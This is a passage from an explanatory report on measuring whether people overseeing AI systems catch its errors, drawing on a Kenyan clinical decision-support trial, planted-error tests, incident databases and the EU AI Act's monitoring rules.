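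The Kenyan trial had similar imbalances. Its largest clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the AI and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with and 585 without. If the clinics with more AI patients also had higher failure rates for other reasons, that would explain the reversal. Differences between officers could have the same effect, since an officer with many patients and many failures has a large effect on the raw totals. The main analysis adjusted for both clinic and officer.

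The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, which fits this explanation. However, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but its interval includes no effect and a small harm, so it does not establish a benefit. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, which are small numbers but not negligible compared with 196 failures.

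The trial was too small to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 to 1 per cent. By a rough calculation on their assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.5 per cent would have taken more than 30,000 patients. Deaths and hospital admissions matter more but are rarer, and simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in them would take over 100,000 patients. The result makes a large effect unlikely, because the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

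### Good advice that officers did not fully follow

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of the officers' decisions clinically justified.

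This suggests that patients lost some of the benefit because officers did not act on sound advice. The panel found 716 decisions unjustified, but officers had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so partial use must account for many of the rest. Even full use might not have changed the main result, since many patients had infections that may clear up within 14 days whatever an officer does.

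Experts also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with the AI had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so this is weaker evidence of better care than it appears.

The control group may have learned from the AI too. An earlier rollout gave it to half the clinicians in 15 Penda clinics until 18 April 2025, four days before the trial began. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used it for weeks, which would make the two groups more alike.

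A research ethics committee approved the trial, but Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product fell outside its remit. The assistant therefore complied with research ethics requirements without being approved as a medical device.

### Use over time

Few organisations can run a trial of every system, but most can record how people use one. The first version of Penda's system worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined logs from all consultations over eight months of 2024 with information from 42 staff. Organisations can use logs to see when use falls and ask staff to help explain why.

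Penda then made the assistant run automatically, so a count of uses showed only that the software was working. Penda needed to measure how clinicians responded. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, describes the measure Penda chose, the "left in red" rate. This is the share of visits in which the AI's last assessment of any part of the record was still red. A high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed.

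To interpret the rate, Penda ran the assistant in *shadow mode* for the half of clinicians without access, recording alerts without showing them. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who did not. Without that comparison, Penda could have credited the AI with corrections that clinicians would have made unaided.

Penda could tell from the log that something was wrong, but had to watch clinicians at work to find one of the causes. The assistant's replies had become too slow to be useful because many people were using it at once, and engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Coaching sessions also revealed that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, too late for the advice to matter.

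Penda also showed clinicians their individual left-in-red rates and how they ranked among their colleagues. Together with weekly coaching, this substantially reduced the rate. But such a target can distort behaviour, because clinicians could lower their rate by obeying a bad alert or by rewording a note until the light changed. The ideal rate is not zero, since about 4 per cent of red alerts in the later trial were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

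### Agreement, overrides and time

The easiest measure to collect is how often people accept a system's output, and it is also easy to misread. As before, let *a* be the system's accuracy, *d* the share of wrong outputs a reviewer catches and *r* the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects. The agreement rate is then

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose two reviewers never reject a right output, so that *r* is zero.

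| | System's accuracy | Wrong outputs caught | Agreement rate | Errors left per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good system | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Careless reviewer, weaker system | 90% | 20% | 98% | 80 |

Two reviewers can each override 2 per cent of outputs even if one checks perfectly and the other hardly checks at all, so a manager cannot tell them apart by that number alone. A change in the rate over time is somewhat more informative. If overrides fall while the system's accuracy stays the same, reviewers are either checking less or rejecting fewer correct outputs, and the manager can find out which only by examining the cases.

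An independent expert can review a random sample of accepted and overridden outputs to find out which decisions were right. This works well when errors are common. But at the invented hospital, where only 2 of 866 cleared films are wrong, a random sample of 100 cleared films would usually contain neither.

Review times also help show whether doctors are checking the films. A doctor who signs a film three seconds after opening it has not searched it, but one who keeps a film open for five minutes may have spent that time on the phone. Short times are therefore stronger evidence of a skipped check than long times are of a real one. The hospital could track the share of cleared films that doctors sign faster than anyone can read them. That share would probably have risen soon after the manager halved the reading time, well before a patient came to harm.

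### Unaided performance

To detect deskilling, an organisation needs results from people working without the system, as in the colonoscopy studies described earlier. The hospital's doctors could read 100 of each month's 1,000 films before seeing the program's result. On average, 4 of those films would show a collapsed lung, or about 48 a year across the whole department, which is too few to judge any one doctor. The hospital could instead test its doctors in an afternoon on stored films with known diagnoses, although they may try harder than usual. Either way, the hospital would need a comparison group, which the Polish study lacked.

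### Planting known errors

If an AI system makes too few errors to test its reviewers, an organisation can insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes measuring automation bias by how often clinicians accept advice known to be incorrect. Strictly, this measures overreliance, which can have causes other than automation bias.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reviewer's true detection rate runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the reviewer might miss between about 10 and 32 of them. A test of this size is too small to rank two ordinary reviewers reliably, though it can identify someone who checks nothing.

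A larger test would narrow the interval, to roughly 48 to 71 per cent if the reviewer caught 48 of 80 planted errors. But planting more errors also changes the conditions under study. Adding 20 wrongly cleared films to the hospital's 866 in one month would make such errors about 11 times as common, and doctors would soon start looking harder. Adding 2 a month would only double the natural rate, but reaching 20 would take ten months. Pooling results across a department is faster, although it can hide one careless doctor among several careful ones.

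The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, or the score will overstate how well the reviewer catches real errors. The system's own past mistakes are a good source. The organisation should also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

### Safeguards for people affected by a test

A planted error must never affect a real patient's care. The hospital could use old films with known diagnoses under invented names, and have the software reveal the test as soon as the doctor signs. The hospital should not attach a false result to a current patient, because the doctor might send the patient home before the hospital corrects it.

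Other settings need different limits. An emergency service should test with recorded calls, outside dispatchers' live shifts, since a minute spent on a test call could delay help for someone else. A child-welfare agency should use closed cases, because a falsely high score could bias a worker's view of a family even after it is corrected. A software company can plant faulty changes in a copy of its code that cannot reach customers.

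Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. Managers should give reviewers time for the extra cases, or the test will take attention away from real ones. The results are most useful for changing workloads, training or the system. If managers use the results mainly to punish individuals, reviewers will have a reason to reject more outputs to be safe.

Someone independent should be able to stop the exercise. The Kenyan trial is a model for this on a larger scale. Its independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Researchers had to notify the board of serious adverse events within 48 hours of learning of them.

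### When the absence of an alert reassures people

Most of these measures concern outputs that a person sees and responds to. Karraz and Shahin draw attention to what people do when a system raises no alert. Their plan for evaluating clinical decision support after deployment, MDEF-AI, traces a chain from the system's design to clinicians' interaction with it, their responses, the quality of their decisions and patient safety. Conditions such as workload and experience can alter every link. Three feedback loops change the chain over time, as clinicians adjust their trust, organisations learn and skills fade.

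The framework's most distinctive idea is *AI omission trust*, the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, without considering how many cases the system misses. Emergency department staff using a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might check a patient's pulse and blood pressure less often because no warning has appeared. Karraz and Shahin derive the idea from existing literature and say it is untested.

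Penda's experience suggests that users interpret an assistant's silence. An early version of its assistant displayed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added a green tick so that they could move on. The tick ended the delay, but it could also add to clinicians' false reassurance when the assistant has missed a problem.

Some of Karraz and Shahin's claims about omission trust go too far. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they limit to advice that is present, but the definition Kahn and colleagues use already includes failing to act because a system raised no alarm. They also argue that making clinicians commit to their own view first cannot help, because a silent system gives them nothing to respond to. But a hospital could require that view for every film, including those the program will clear, before the clinician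 sees any result. The heart-sound experiment gives a different reason to doubt that this would catch more errors.

When an AI system gives no alert and a doctor misses a diagnosis, the incident report may list only the doctor's omission. Software can log its low-risk scores as well as its alerts, which would leave a record of the system's part in the error, but an investigator would still have to think of looking for the scores.

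Karraz and Shahin propose measuring omission trust by comparing how often clinicians make independent checks when the AI gives no warning with how often they make them without AI. To make the comparison fair, a hospital could randomly assign half its nurses to see the sepsis program's warnings and run the program in shadow mode, with its warnings hidden, for the rest. In both groups, it would look only at patients for whom the program raised no warning. If nurses who could not see the program's warnings rechecked 60 per cent of these patients within an hour, and nurses who could see them rechecked 45 per cent, the 15-point gap would probably be due to the program.

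Fewer checks are not necessarily harmful, since nurses may be spending the time on patients at higher risk. The hospital would therefore also need to count patients who deteriorated without a warning and measure how long staff took to notice. Such cases are rare, so the hospital might have to combine several years of data or work with other hospitals.

### What incident records show

Incident databases can reveal kinds of harm that an organisation did not think to measure. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm, based on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database.

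| Mechanism | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers built the system to do harm |
| Misuse | Someone turns an ordinary system to harmful ends |
| Attack | Someone interferes with the system itself |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or is biased |
| Failure of human oversight | People and the system fail as a team |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but has harmful side effects where it is used |

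"Misuse" here means malicious use, not overreliance. Interaction failures fall mainly under the last two mechanisms. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled incidents to AI failure, the most common mechanism. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so people may also have failed to catch the error in some of those 89.

In a British case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English test, and the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings. The company declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed. It declared more than half of the flagged results invalid and the rest questionable, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. A flag rate that high should have stopped the process. Noticing it required no expertise in voices, but someone had to look at the total as well as at individual recordings.

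People may follow a system out of fear as well as trust. American doctors told Hoffmann's sources that they followed NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, because they feared losing their licences if they seemed to prescribe too much. Some patients in real pain then struggled to get medicine. Training doctors to question the score would not remove their fear of losing their licences.

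Chicago's ShotSpotter, a system of microphones for detecting gunfire, is a clearer case of harm caused through effects on the wider organisation. It led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and an evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers later and made fewer arrests. To reach those callers sooner, the police would have had to send fewer officers to alerts or employ more officers. Checking each alert more carefully after officers had arrived would not have shortened the callers' wait.

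*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026), a larger study, collected 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the financial filings of companies that had provided or deployed the AI. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. The researchers checked whether each company had mentioned the relevant type of risk before or after the incident.

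| Where the harm arose | Incidents | Type of risk never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own capabilities | 1,107 | 484 (44%) |
| Human interaction | 472 | 276 (58%) |
| Wider effects on society | 315 | 190 (60%) |

The table leaves out seven incidents for which companies had stopped disclosing the type of risk. Human interaction accounts for about a quarter of the rest, but 472 is not a count of interaction failures, because the category covers deception, manipulation and exploitation by users as well as overreliance. It includes, for example, hackers who persuaded Meta's support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. But Allmendinger and colleagues classify a wrong output that harmed the person it concerned under the system's capabilities, so a doctor's failure to catch the output might not be counted.

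"Never disclosed" means only that a company's filings did not mention that type of risk. It does not show that the company hid an incident or broke the law. The share of all matched incidents whose type of risk went unmentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the matched incidents, so their filings are a poor substitute for records of what happened.

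Both studies depend largely on news reports, which favour dramatic harms and large, English-speaking companies. Hoffmann expects this to under-represent integration harm. Gradual damage, such as pupils learning less, is seldom recorded as an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues could not match most of their incidents to filings, partly because firms such as OpenAI were not listed companies. Like the 695 agent incidents described earlier, these records cannot show how often a kind of failure happens.

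### What monitoring law requires about users

The EU's AI Act will require more systematic monitoring of high-risk systems than newspapers can provide. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's design requirements. These include effective human oversight, so a strict regulator could ask for evidence that the people overseeing a system notice its errors. But the article does not list any measure of users' behaviour, and a provider might try to comply by reporting only accuracy figures.

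Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to monitor it on the basis of the provider's instructions. A hospital will have to track overrides or test its reviewers if the instructions require it, but if they mention only error messages and downtime, the hospital can argue that it need not look further. The duty to keep logs also helps little, because a log of the program's outputs does not show whether a doctor looked at the film.

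Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death to which the system contributed directly or indirectly. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these reports go to the authorities, not to the public. The rule could cover a patient who died after a doctor accepted a wrong result, if somebody recognised the connection. It is unlikely to cover a program that staff have muted, because the patients it would have helped look like ordinary missed cases.

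Monitoring users also means collecting personal data about employees, such as how fast each doctor reads and how many errors each one misses. Data protection law therefore limits what an employer can collect and how it can use the results. The invented hospital could respect those limits by reporting most figures for the whole department. Neither article clearly requires the hospital to measure how carefully doctors read cleared films, so it would have to choose to do so.
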